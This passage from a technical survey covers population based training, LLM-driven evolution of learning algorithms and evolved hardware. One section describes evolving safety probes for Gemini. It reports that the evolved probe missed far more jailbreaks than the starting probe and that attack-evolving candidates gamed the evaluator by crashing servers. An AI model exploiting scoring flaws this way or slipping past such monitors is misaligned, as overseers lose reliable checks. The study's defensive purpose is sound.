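B and D began round 2 with identical weights, and D, which had the lower learning rate, finished three points ahead. Under PBT, this result favors the lower rate, but cutting the learning rate often raises the score at once, whether or not it helps in the long run. Smaller steps let a model settle into the nearest good solution but make it less likely to reach a better one further away. This disadvantage appears only later, after selection has removed the models with higher rates.

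Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, compared a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule with one found by population based training (PBT) on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition task. The hand-tuned schedule keeps the learning rate high until the 30th pass through the data and then cuts it in three steps. PBT, with 50 models, began cutting it almost immediately. New models trained with the hand-tuned schedule reached 76.6% accuracy, while those trained with PBT's schedule reached 71.7%.

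Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, describe two ways frequent selection goes wrong. In hyperparameter collapse, agents with lower learning rates keep winning the short comparisons until no high learning rates are left. In diversity collapse, repeated copying fills the population with near-identical agents stuck at the same solution. Diversity collapse can happen even when the hyperparameters never change. In experiments where every agent had the same fixed settings, copying could still leave the population performing worse than agents trained separately.

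Both problems show in the logs. The most useful plot traces the best model's ancestry back through every copy and shows its learning rate on a logarithmic scale. Many good schedules end with a falling rate, but a steep fall across the whole population in the first rounds, followed by a flat score, is a warning sign. In one such run on Humanoid, a simulated walking task, the score stopped improving after 340 million steps. Agents on Humanoid can settle into poor solutions, such as running on one leg, and an agent that leaves one scores worse before it can score better. If diversity had collapsed, the log of copies would show nearly all members descending from one recent ancestor.

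A comparison with random search gives firmer evidence. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019) describes random search as PBT with an infinitely long interval between selections, so if random search wins with the same number of models, selection has probably done harm. On Walker2D, another walking task, which method scored higher depended on how long training ran. PBT led random search by 3,822 points to 3,309 after 50 million steps, but after a billion steps PBT had reached only 3,870 and random search 7,005.

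### Selecting at several intervals

Longer intervals between selections make PBT less greedy, but they also leave bad models running longer and allow fewer changes to the settings. The best interval depends on the task. When Doulazmi and colleagues tried four intervals, selecting every 50 million steps worked best on Humanoid and every 25 million on HalfCheetah.

Their remedy, MF-PBT, uses all four intervals at once. It divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. Within each group, mutated copies of the top quarter replace the bottom quarter. Agents in the third quarter can give way to better agents from other groups, under a rule that depends on which group is faster:

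- If the better agent comes from a slower group, the fast group copies its weights and hyperparameters. The fast group has probably become stuck, and the copy gives it a new start.
- If the better agent comes from a faster group, the slow group copies only its weights and uses the hyperparameters of its own best agent. This keeps prematurely low learning rates out of the slow group.

The table gives typical scores over seven repetitions (the average of the middle half), with higher scores better:

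| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

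MF-PBT also matched or beat PBT at each of the four single intervals, so its main benefit is that the user does not have to know which interval is best. The experiments tuned only the learning rate and a setting that encourages agents to vary their actions. Doulazmi and colleagues chose these two because they are especially prone to collapse. The advantage may therefore be smaller for other settings.

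An earlier remedy by Dalibard and Jaderberg, FIRE PBT, judges some models by how fast they improve instead of by their current score. It reached 76.5% on ImageNet, almost matching the hand-tuned schedule, but it used 50 models, which took 200 days of computing on one TPU core, compared with 4 days for a single run.

### Restarting with longer intervals

A population of eight is too small to split into useful groups. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2026) keep it whole in IPBT, the method they present in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*. IPBT first selects after every 1% of the training budget. Each time progress stalls, it restarts and doubles the interval between selections. Progress counts as stalled if the smoothed best score fails to rise for three selections in a row or has gained less than one standard deviation over the last 15.

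A restart has to move the models away from a poor solution without discarding all their training. IPBT gives half of them new random weights. For the other half, it multiplies the old weights by 0.2 and adds a little random noise. It also draws new hyperparameters at random for half the population and chooses those for the other half by Bayesian optimisation, based on how well the descendants of earlier starting values did.

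Chebykin and colleagues tested IPBT on four image-classification and four reinforcement-learning tasks, repeating each experiment eight times. Every search had a budget of eight full training runs. IPBT did significantly better than random search and two other conventional methods. It also beat four of five earlier PBT variants, even when their results came from the best of four intervals for each task, which took four times as much computing. The fifth, BG-PBT, is a Bayesian variant that also restarts. With the best interval, it scored slightly higher than IPBT, but the difference was not significant.

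Keeping IPBT's interval constant instead of doubling it substantially reduced performance. This supports the idea that the selection interval causes much of PBT's greediness. No one has directly compared IPBT with MF-PBT, and none of the tests used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

### What the theory proves

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) analyses a simplified version of population-based training (PBT). Each model trains by gradient steps with random noise, and from time to time a copy of another model replaces it. The model to copy is chosen with probability proportional to e^F, where F is its fitness, and the copied hyperparameters receive a random mutation.

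They first prove that as the number of models grows and the gaps between possible replacements shrink, chance matters less and the spread of weights and hyperparameters follows a deterministic equation. The proof assumes that the training noise is equally strong in every direction, that the loss and the fitness both change at a limited rate, and that fitness is bounded. Even a simple quadratic loss breaks the limit on how fast the loss can change, but the researchers' simulations with such a loss behaved as the theorem predicts.

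They then consider training that is so fast compared with selection that the weights θ settle into a stable distribution μ(θ | h) for each set of hyperparameters h. Selection then acts on an effective fitness,

F̄(h) = log ∫ e^F(θ,h) μ(θ | h) dθ

which is a kind of average over all the models that training with h might produce. If h* maximises this fitness and m(t) is the population's average setting at time t, the second theorem gives

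|m(t) − h*|² ≤ e^(−t) · |m(0) − h*|² + (1 − e^(−t)) · ε/2

for any chosen tolerance ε. The average therefore approaches the best setting exponentially fast, to within the tolerance. This requires that h* is the only maximum, that the starting population covers it, that fitness falls away from it in a regular manner, and that selection is strong enough. The proof does not cover selection by rank, such as replacing the bottom 20%, which is what most PBT systems use.

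We can learn little about greediness from the theorem, which applies only if training settles completely between selections. In that case, every setting has shown its full effect before selection, so the problem doesn't arise. The settled distribution also doesn't depend on the starting weights, so copying them brings no benefit and a single fixed setting is best. In practice, PBT selects long before training settles, which is why it can find useful schedules and also why it can be greedy.

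One practical suggestion from the analysis is to judge models by an average of recent scores. In a test with 500 networks learning to balance a pole on a cart, averaging over a longer period made the scores less noisy and sped up learning.

### When PBT is worth its cost

PBT with eight members uses about as much computing as eight full runs, so the fair comparison is with eight separate runs from which the user keeps the best. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, made that comparison in November, training a language model with four billion parameters to solve puzzles. Each method had 2,112 GPU-hours. One test started from settings that the researchers had tuned by hand, and the other from plausible but poor ones, including a learning rate twice as high. The table gives accuracy on test puzzles, with the best model chosen on separate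 validation puzzles:

| Method | Tuned start, average | Tuned start, best | Poor start, average | Poor start, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| PBT without mutation | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| PBT | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

PBT improved the best model by almost 31 percentage points when the settings were poor, but by only 0.1 when they were good. Most of the larger gain came from copying weights, which let failing runs continue from better ones, and mutation added about six more points. The GPU-hours exclude the trial runs used for manual tuning, much of which PBT makes unnecessary.

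Settings tuned for one model may also work less well for another. On a different set of reasoning tasks, Xu and colleagues used the same starting settings for a nine-billion-parameter model as for the smaller one. The best model reached 64.1% with PBT and 59.4% with separate runs. These comparisons each used only one PBT population, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the whole search were repeated.

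Their version guards against hasty copying in several ways. A model must be in the bottom quarter and well behind the leader before another replaces it, and at least 40 minutes must pass between changes to the same model. Comparisons use models that have had equal computing time. In the tuned run, the learning rate rose early and fell later, instead of dropping sharply from the start.

A population can train on the budget of a single learner, as eight learners did in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), copying only weights. They came first among the reinforcement-learning methods in eight of 18 experimental settings, but further analysis showed that the advantage did not depend on selection.

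It also matters whether the user wants a trained model or a schedule to reuse. Chebykin and colleagues trained new models with the schedules that IPBT had found. On CIFAR-100, an image-classification task, accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 73.0% in the original search, so the schedules from one search could be reused in many later runs. On Humanoid, a reinforcement-learning task, the score fell from 9,272 to 6,939. In reinforcement learning, the user may therefore have to train a whole population each time.

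PBT is most attractive when training is unstable, good settings are unknown and there are enough machines to train all the models at once. If a well-tested schedule already exists, separate runs are simpler and may produce an equally good best model. Ordinary PBT is risky for a long run whose best selection interval is unknown, and MF-PBT or IPBT is safer.

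## Evolving the code of a learning algorithm

Tuning can only choose values for settings already in the program. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from an algorithmic change, which rewrites how the model learns. Common targets are the update rule, which turns gradients into parameter changes; the architecture, which sets the calculations the model performs; and the loss function, which defines the error that training reduces. An evolutionary search for such changes uses program text as the genotype.

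Agents that are free to edit the code do not always make a change of this kind. Chi and colleagues gave coding agents ten research repositories and four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in each, then ran the resulting code from scratch. On their scale, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best attainable result scores 1.0. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and 124 of them scored below the original. Among the submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted only settings such as hyperparameters, run length and model size, and these averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed the objective, the learning rule or the training data, and averaged 0.226. Agents made this second kind of change more often when they ran with more reasoning effort, so the extra effort may explain part of the difference.

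Program text is also hard to mutate because, as Holland observed, a random edit usually breaks it. Early projects therefore wrote candidate programs in a small, simple language and filtered out failures using little computation. Current systems use a language model to write the edits.

### AutoML-Zero and Lion

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms. Each candidate had one function to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The search built these functions from 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, without derivatives or ready-made machine-learning concepts. The first candidates were empty programs. In each cycle, the search drew candidates at random, typically ten, then added a mutated copy of the best one to the population and deleted the oldest candidate.

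The evolved program depended on the tasks used to evaluate it. With a single artificial task, evolution wrote the right weights into the program. Fixed weights no longer worked with 100 tasks that each needed different ones, and evolution produced a two-layer neural network that learned its weights by gradient descent. That experiment allowed only the operations such a network needs. With the longer list of operations, the best evolved algorithm distinguished pairs of image types with 84.1% accuracy, versus 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

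To make sense of the code, the researchers then used software to remove the instructions that had no effect. They tested which of the remaining instructions mattered by deleting them from the evolved program or inserting them into simpler ones. Some formulas gave a good setting only by coincidence. For example, a line might compute the learning rate by multiplying two stored values whose product happened to suit the search tasks. The team replaced such lines with tunable constants. They could not explain why, with ten image classes, 24 of 30 searches derived the learning rate from the average of the model's weights, while none of the 30 control searches did.

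In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues searched only for the update rule. They started from AdamW, the standard optimiser for neural networks. For each parameter, AdamW stores a fading average of the gradients and another of their squares, and divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. They built mutations from 45 mathematical functions, and the search used about 3,000 TPU chip-days.

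To keep evaluations under 20 minutes, each candidate trained only a small model, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. During a search, scores on the small tasks could keep rising while results on larger tasks got worse. The team therefore retested promising candidates on tasks 10 times and then 100 times larger, and dropped those that failed to beat AdamW.

The winning program still contained a good deal of clutter. It computed a hyperbolic cosine and then overwrote the result without using it. Two other functions made no measurable difference. It also divided a number m by √(m²), which is a roundabout way of finding whether m is positive or negative. With rounded constants, its memory of past gradients worked in two steps:

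m = 0.9v + 0.1g, then v ← 1.1m − 0.1g

Here g is the current gradient and v the stored average. Substituting m into the second equation gives v ← 0.99v + 0.01g, so a single step is enough. After this clean-up, the optimiser, which the team named Lion, consists of two lines:

w ← w − η · (sign(0.9v + 0.1g) + λw)

v ← 0.99v + 0.01g

where w is a parameter, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Apart from the weight decay, every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down. Lion stores one average per parameter where AdamW stores two, which saves memory.

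Lion raised one vision model's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 77.4%. Language models trained with it on 300 billion tokens predicted text no better than those trained with an established optimiser, although they did slightly better on other tests. Google uses Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the abrupt sign function can keep some models from converging. A separate search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also arrived at sign-based updates, which is some evidence that Lion's central step was not a fluke.

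### How AlphaEvolve works

When a language model writes the mutations, it can change several related lines in a single mutation and draw on published programming knowledge. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind first described in May 2025, works this way.

The user supplies a complete program, which can be crude, and puts comment markers around the blocks that the system may change. The user also writes a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. For an image classifier, the marked blocks might hold the architecture and the optimiser, while the scoring function stays outside them. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

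1. Take a parent program from the archive, along with several other programs as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for changing the parent. The user can add equations, code or research papers.
3. Have the language model write edits, each consisting of the exact lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
4. Apply the edits and run the new program in the evaluator.
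5. Store the program and its scores in the archive.

In Google DeepMind's illustration, the prompt contains a classifier with 86.2% accuracy and an earlier one with 79.6%. The language model's reply increases the number of residual blocks (groups of layers) from three to six and replaces the Adam optimiser with AdamW.

Evaluating one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can run the tests in order of difficulty and stop when a candidate does badly. The archive has to keep good programs without filling up with near-copies of the best one. Its design draws on the older ideas of keeping the best program of each of many types and dividing the population into "islands" that evolve separately.

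One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results came from evolving a learning algorithm. The starting program used gradients to look for ways of multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed the program's optimiser, starting values and loss function, including adding a penalty that pushes the numbers towards whole and half values. The evolved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the previous best, which was based on a method from 1969.

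AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for splitting large matrix multiplications into pieces, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. Engineers collected matrix shapes, used half of them in the search, and tested the rule on the other half. The rule decides only how to divide the work and doesn't change the underlying calculation, which limits what could go wrong.

### Saving evaluations with ShinkaEvolve

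Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, present an open-source system that aims to get good results from far fewer evaluations. One change is in how it chooses parents. The chance of choosing program i is proportional to

σ(λ(Fᵢ − F_median)) · 1/(1 + Nᵢ)

where Fᵢ is its fitness, Nᵢ is the number of offspring it already has, λ sets how strongly fitness counts, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose that a strong program has a fitness factor of 0.9 and eight offspring. Its weight is 0.9/9 = 0.1. A program of median fitness with no offspring has a weight of 0.5, so the search is five times as likely to choose it. This steers the search towards good programs that it has not yet explored.

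ShinkaEvolve also tries to avoid evaluating the same idea twice. It converts each new program into a list of numbers that represents its content and compares the list with those of programs on the same island. If the similarity is above 0.95, a language model checks whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system can reject it before running it. The system also sends more requests to the language models that have recently produced the largest improvements, and periodically adds a summary of what has worked to the prompts.

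ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result on a standard puzzle, packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It did so within 150 evaluations, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. Rejecting near-duplicate programs helped considerably, but having a language model judge the close cases added little.

These savings matter most when each evaluation trains a model. Lange and colleagues evolved a loss function for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Such a model needs a term in its loss that spreads the work among the experts. Each evaluation trained a model with 556 million parameters, so the search ran for only 30 iterations. The evolved loss adds a penalty when an expert receives less than a minimum share of the text. It also did better than the standard loss on a model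 with 2.7 billion parameters, at all three strengths the researchers tried.

### Evolving a probe for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, as part of a safeguard. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Because Gemini computes the activations anyway, running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to have a language model judge the prompt.

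Prompts can run to a million tokens, and training on long ones cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The starting program was an attention probe, which gives every token a score and a weight, then averages the scores using those weights. In a long prompt, thousands of harmless tokens can dilute the few that reveal an attack. In tests, this probe missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

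AlphaEvolve's evaluator trained each candidate on short prompts and measured its errors on separate validation data, which included some long prompts. The score was the largest of several weighted error rates, so a candidate could improve its score only by reducing its largest weighted error rate. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 200 and missed attacks a weight of 4, since nearly all real requests are harmless. The score left out jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past safeguards.

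A single run produced about 2,500 candidates. One early successful candidate replaced the average with a maximum. It computed several scores for each token, took the highest value of each score in the prompt, and combined these values with learned weights, so a short suspicious passage counts fully however long the prompt is. The team had already designed a probe on the same principle by hand, but the starting program did not contain it.

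The final program was more complicated. From the processed activations hₜ of token t, it computed a set of features

Vₜ = (A hₜ) ⊙ softplus(B hₜ)

where A and B are tables of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The softplus function is always positive, so the part with B works like a volume control for each feature. The probe took both the highest and the lowest value of each feature over the whole prompt and combined them into one score. Extra penalties during training kept the weights small and the features distinct.

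Before the final tests, the researchers retrained the evolved probes on their latest training data. The overall error in the table is a weighted average that also covers other kinds of prompt:

| Classifier | Overall test error | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Missed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (starting program) | 3.53% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
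| AlphaEvolve, early program | 2.87% | 7.8% | 1.1% | 42.3% |
| AlphaEvolve, final program | 2.53% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 11.3% |
| Hand-designed probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judging each prompt | 2.04% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

The evolved probe reduced the overall error by 28% and tied with the hand-designed one. When the team resampled the results, each came out ahead about half the time. The evolved probe missed far more known jailbreaks than the starting program. The search did not select against these misses because jailbreaks did not affect the score. But the evolved probe missed fewer attacks in another test set, where a language model had hidden the request inside a story (27.6%, compared with 43.4%).

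Test results improved less than the validation scores had suggested. Kramár and colleagues think a large early drop in validation error was due to chance. A probe's performance depends partly on its random starting weights, and selection favours probes with lucky ones. If 2,500 equally good candidates had independent, bell-shaped noise in their scores, the top scorer would appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. The team reduced this noise by training each candidate from several random starts.

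The search used some long prompts of a kind that the rest of the study reserved for testing. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this distorted the results much, because the evolved probe also did well with another language model and public data sets. But the public data sets do not involve a shift from short to long prompts, and the evolved probe did no better on them than the starting program, so those results cannot confirm its advantage on long prompts.

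The team also found scoring exploits. In a separate run that evolved test attacks, some candidates earned credit by crashing the servers, because the evaluator counted a missing reply as a success. Counting missing replies as failures mostly solved the problem. Late in the probe search, programs began including comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one prompt had asked for a crazy idea.

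Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run and checking the results on measures that the search does not optimise. If those measures lag behind the score, they recommend finding out why and fixing the evaluator before running a larger search. They consider the method promising for safety problems that can be reduced to one or a few numbers, but warn that building a sound evaluator takes a lot of work.

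### Evolution compared with independent sampling

A simpler approach is to have the same language model write many programs independently and keep the best. If this works as well as evolutionary search, there is little reason to maintain an archive or show the model its earlier programs.

Developers of evolutionary systems have reported worse results when every edit starts from the same initial program. A version of AlphaEvolve that worked this way did clearly worse on both mathematical problems in Google DeepMind's test, and Lange and colleagues found the same on circle packing. Two studies from IBM Research in autumn 2026 questioned how researchers make such comparisons.

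*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, September 2026) examined how the ranking of evolutionary methods depends on the budget. It compared OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule, and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. Each method ran 40 times on each of five tasks, for 200 iterations per run, using the model GPT-5 mini.

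On Cloudcast, a task about planning data transfers, EvoX had the worst average result from a single run but the best result when each method kept the best of its 40 runs. The best way to divide a budget also varied by method. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Papers in this field usually report between one and three runs, so the method they rank first may depend on the budget they chose. The study used independent sampling only as a reference line.

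The October study made the direct comparison. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analysed the same design of 600 runs alongside 8,000 independent attempts at each task. They measured cost in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. One evolved candidate cost between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because its prompt included earlier programs, while an independent attempt cost 4,000 to 6,000. For the same number of tokens, sampling therefore got about six times as many attempts. The table divides evolution's best score by sampling's at equal token cost, so a value above 1 favours evolution:

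| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (spreading points in a triangle) | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| Cloudcast | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution had a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, where improving existing programs kept producing better ones. Counting tokens explains less of the change than the title suggests, since the average advantage was 9% at equal numbers of programs and 7% at equal tokens. Checking the programs' output made a much bigger difference. AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler had seemed five times as good as sampling's because it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Once the researchers required complete schedules, the advantage shrank to 2%.

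The strongest reply in favour of evolution is that the comparison stopped too early, because the independent samples ran out about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary runs. By then, doubling the number of samples no longer improved circle packing and improved PRISM and transaction scheduling by less than 0.5%, while evolution was still making progress. Oved and colleagues accept that their figures are therefore lower bounds.

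The advantage also depends on the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat sampling by an average of 30% on the three scheduling and planning tasks, and by 53–59% on Cloudcast. With GPT-5 mini, the two methods had been roughly level on Cloudcast. Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026. Percentages can also make a lead look smaller than it is. AlphaEvolve set a new record for circle packing by raising the total from 2.6340 to 2.6358, a gain of 0.07%, so a 4% lead on that task is substantial.

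Independent sampling is a sensible first step when evaluating a candidate takes little compute, and evolution becomes more attractive once more samples stop helping. But evaluating a learning algorithm often takes a lot of compute. None of the five tasks required training a model, and a comparison by tokens leaves out the compute used to run the programs. If each candidate needs hours of training, sampling six times as many candidates means six times as many training runs, so evolution may use less compute overall despite its longer prompts.

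## Setting up the evolution of a circuit

The genotype of a circuit can describe logic gates, single transistors or bare pieces of metal. The engineer has to choose among these, and also decide whether to score candidates in a simulator or on real hardware and which of the usual rules of circuit design to enforce.

### What the genotype encodes

The most direct genotype for an FPGA is the string of bits in its configuration memory. Thompson, in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources*, describes a logic block with two inputs. The inputs have four possible combinations, and the block needs an output for each, so four bits select one of its 16 possible functions. Other bits set the wiring. This genotype suits only one type of chip.

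A netlist lists a circuit's components and the connections between them. It can describe a circuit for any chip, or one that isn't designed for a particular chip. In one simulated experiment, Thompson used 24 bits to encode each of 100 logic gates. Three bits specified the gate's function, 16 specified the sources of its two inputs, and five were unused.

The encoding that Mrazek and Vasicek, in *Acceleration of Transistor-Level Evolution using Xilinx Zynq Platform*, use goes down to transistors, which act as switches. An n-type transistor conducts when its control input is 1, and a p-type transistor conducts when it is 0. Their example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. The supply voltage has the label 0, A has 1, B has 2 and ground has 3. Each later node has two sources and a type:

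| Node | Sources | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 1 | p-type | Passes the supply voltage when A is 0 |
| 5 | 1, 3 | n-type | Passes ground when A is 1 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | Junction | Joins nodes 4 and 5, giving the opposite of A |
| 7 | 2, 5 | p-type | Unused |
| 8 | 2, 6 | n-type | Passes the opposite of A when B is 1 |
| 9 | 1, 2 | p-type | Passes A when B is 0 |
| 10 | 8, 9 | Junction | Joins nodes 8 and 9 |
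| 11 | 1, 9 | Junction | Unused |

The genotype ends with 10, which makes node 10 the output. The circuit needs only four transistors, but its output is weak whenever A is 0, because an n-type transistor passes a 1 at reduced voltage and a p-type transistor passes a 0 at raised voltage. An encoding based on gates would hide this flaw. Mrazek and Vasicek's fitness function gives 5 points for a correct output at full strength, 2 for a correct but weak one and none for a wrong one, so this circuit would score 14 out of 20.

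The unused nodes can help the search because mutations can change them without harming the circuit, and a later mutation can connect them. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands argue in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that such neutral changes make a population much less likely to get stuck. Mrazek and Vasicek's search encourages these changes by replacing a parent with its offspring when the two have the same score.

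At radio frequencies the shape of the metal matters as much as the components, so the genotype can be a picture of the metal. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Deep Learning*, divide part of a circuit board into 15 by 15 tiles. One bit per tile sets whether that tile has metal, which allows about 5 × 10⁶⁷ layouts. The tiles overlap by 40% so that those that would otherwise touch only at a corner connect reliably.

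An encoding can also build in symmetry. Thompson and colleagues point out that if a genotype describes the left and right halves of a design separately, evolution has to find the same solution twice. A genotype that describes one half and copies it avoids this, but rules out asymmetric designs.

### Simulator or real hardware

In extrinsic evolution, a simulator scores every candidate, and engineers build only the final design. In intrinsic evolution, a computer loads each candidate onto a reconfigurable chip and measures how the chip behaves.

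Testing candidate circuits on real hardware can be very fast. In *Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits*, Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel used a purpose-built chip with 256 programmable transistors. They measured each candidate at 512 combinations of input voltages and scored about 118 candidates a second. At that rate, 5,000 generations of 50 candidates take about 35 minutes. The search found good NOR and NAND gates, the simplest of the five kinds it tried. Its best XOR gate had a typical error of 470 millivolts, too large to count as a success.

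Simulating transistors in detail takes much longer. The usual tool is SPICE, a program that calculates the voltages and currents throughout a circuit. Mrazek and Vasicek replaced it with a simpler simulator, built in an FPGA, that has seven signal levels, including weak 0 and weak 1. Evolution ran about ten times as fast on the FPGA as it did with an optimised software version. They evolved logic circuits with up to five inputs. A five-input circuit has 32 input combinations to test, and each extra input doubles that number, so a circuit with 20 inputs has more than a million.

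A simulator lets the engineer inspect every internal voltage, and its results do not depend on the quirks of one chip. But evolution can exploit a simulator's mistakes just as easily as a chip's quirks. Mrazek and Vasicek describe an earlier project whose simulator modelled transistors too crudely and tended to produce circuits that worked incorrectly. They also describe the opposite mismatch, in which another researcher evolved logic gates on a transistor chip and about half of them failed in simulation. Those circuits had worked on the chip, so they probably relied on properties that the simulator left out.

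A circuit that controls a robot also needs a world to act in, and simulating that world faster than real time can shorten each test. Thompson warns that a controller evolved in a world running 100 times too fast has to run 100 times slower in the real one. Engineers cannot slow down the physics of silicon, so they have to give the circuit an adjustable clock or components with adjustable speeds. Either one limits the designs the search can consider.

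### Which design rules to impose

Conventional digital design relies on rules that let designers ignore most of the physics. Suppose a signal A goes directly to one input of an AND gate and through an inverter to the other. The two inputs should always be opposite, making the output 0. But if a real inverter takes a nanosecond to respond when A changes from 0 to 1, both inputs are 1 for that nanosecond and the gate can produce a false pulse.

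A clock makes this harmless. If the next part of the circuit reads the output only once every ten nanoseconds, the pulse has time to die away first. The designer can then treat every signal as a 0 or 1 and ignore the voltages in between.

Thompson and colleagues describe the usual design strategy as divide and conquer. Engineers split a system into modules and work on each one separately, which limits how much a person has to think about at once. This works only if the modules affect one another in a few well-defined ways, so engineers also have to prevent unplanned interactions.

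An evolutionary search can follow the same rules. They leave fewer possible designs, including some that engineers know can do the job. A clocked circuit of standard gates should behave the same way on every chip of the same model, and software can prove its logic correct. Without such rules, a circuit with feedback may work for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour. Fitness tests are usually too short to reveal this.

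Thompson argues for unconstrained evolution, which drops these rules. The rules are there to stop effects that a designer's simplified model leaves out from disrupting the circuit. Intrinsic evolution has no such model, because it scores what the real circuit does, so it can use glitches and interference between wires that would be a nuisance to a designer. Unclocked gates can also carry information in the exact timing of their pulses, which lets a small circuit do more. The Sussex group's evolved tone detector was considerably smaller than a conventional design with the same resources would have been.

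Freedom to use unconventional designs may also make a good circuit easier to reach. Engineers plan a conventional circuit from the top down, and evolution may have no way to reach it through small changes that each leave the circuit at least as good as before. An unusual circuit may be reachable this way. However, Thompson and colleagues cite an argument that evolution needs some modularity, because otherwise a mutation that improves one function will often damage others. They accept that modules may help, but expect evolved modules to look very different from an engineer's.

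Thompson still sees a use for clocks. Gates respond in nanoseconds while a robot's motors need signals lasting milliseconds or more, and a clock, perhaps with an evolved frequency, can let the gates produce signals that long. He also recognises that a circuit free to use everything on one chip may fail on another.

The case for removing design rules is strongest for intrinsic evolution, which tests circuits on real hardware. A simulator contains only the physics programmed into it, so removing the rules there gives the search less to exploit and makes it more likely to reach designs that the simulator evaluates incorrectly. Most of the evolved designs that engineers have built came from simulators and from searches with firm limits on form.

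### Koza's analog circuits

In the 1990s, John Koza and his colleagues evolved analog circuits, which work with continuous voltages instead of 0s and 1s. They used genetic programming, in which each genotype is a small program that builds a circuit when run. The engineer supplies little more than the number of inputs and outputs, the types of component available and a fitness function. The search chooses the connections and the size of each component. The group used this method to evolve eight kinds of circuit, including an amplifier, a temperature sensor and a filter that blocks high frequencies.

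The group later listed 21 results, not all of them circuits, that matched patented inventions. Eleven infringed the patents, and ten did the same job in a way that avoided them. Six of the 21 matched analog circuits patented since the start of 2000. These matches are good evidence that evolution can reach designs that patent offices consider inventive, but weaker evidence that the circuits would work when built, because their scores came from a simulator.

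### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission put evolved antennas into orbit. Its three satellites were each about half a metre across, and their antennas had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. Linden, Hornby and colleagues wrote each genotype as a tree of instructions for bending wire. One instruction adds a straight piece of a given length, and others rotate the building direction about one of three axes. The first version built one arm and copied it three times around the centre.

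An electromagnetic simulator provided the measurements for the fitness function, which the search tried to minimise:

F = reflection × gain error × number of weak directions

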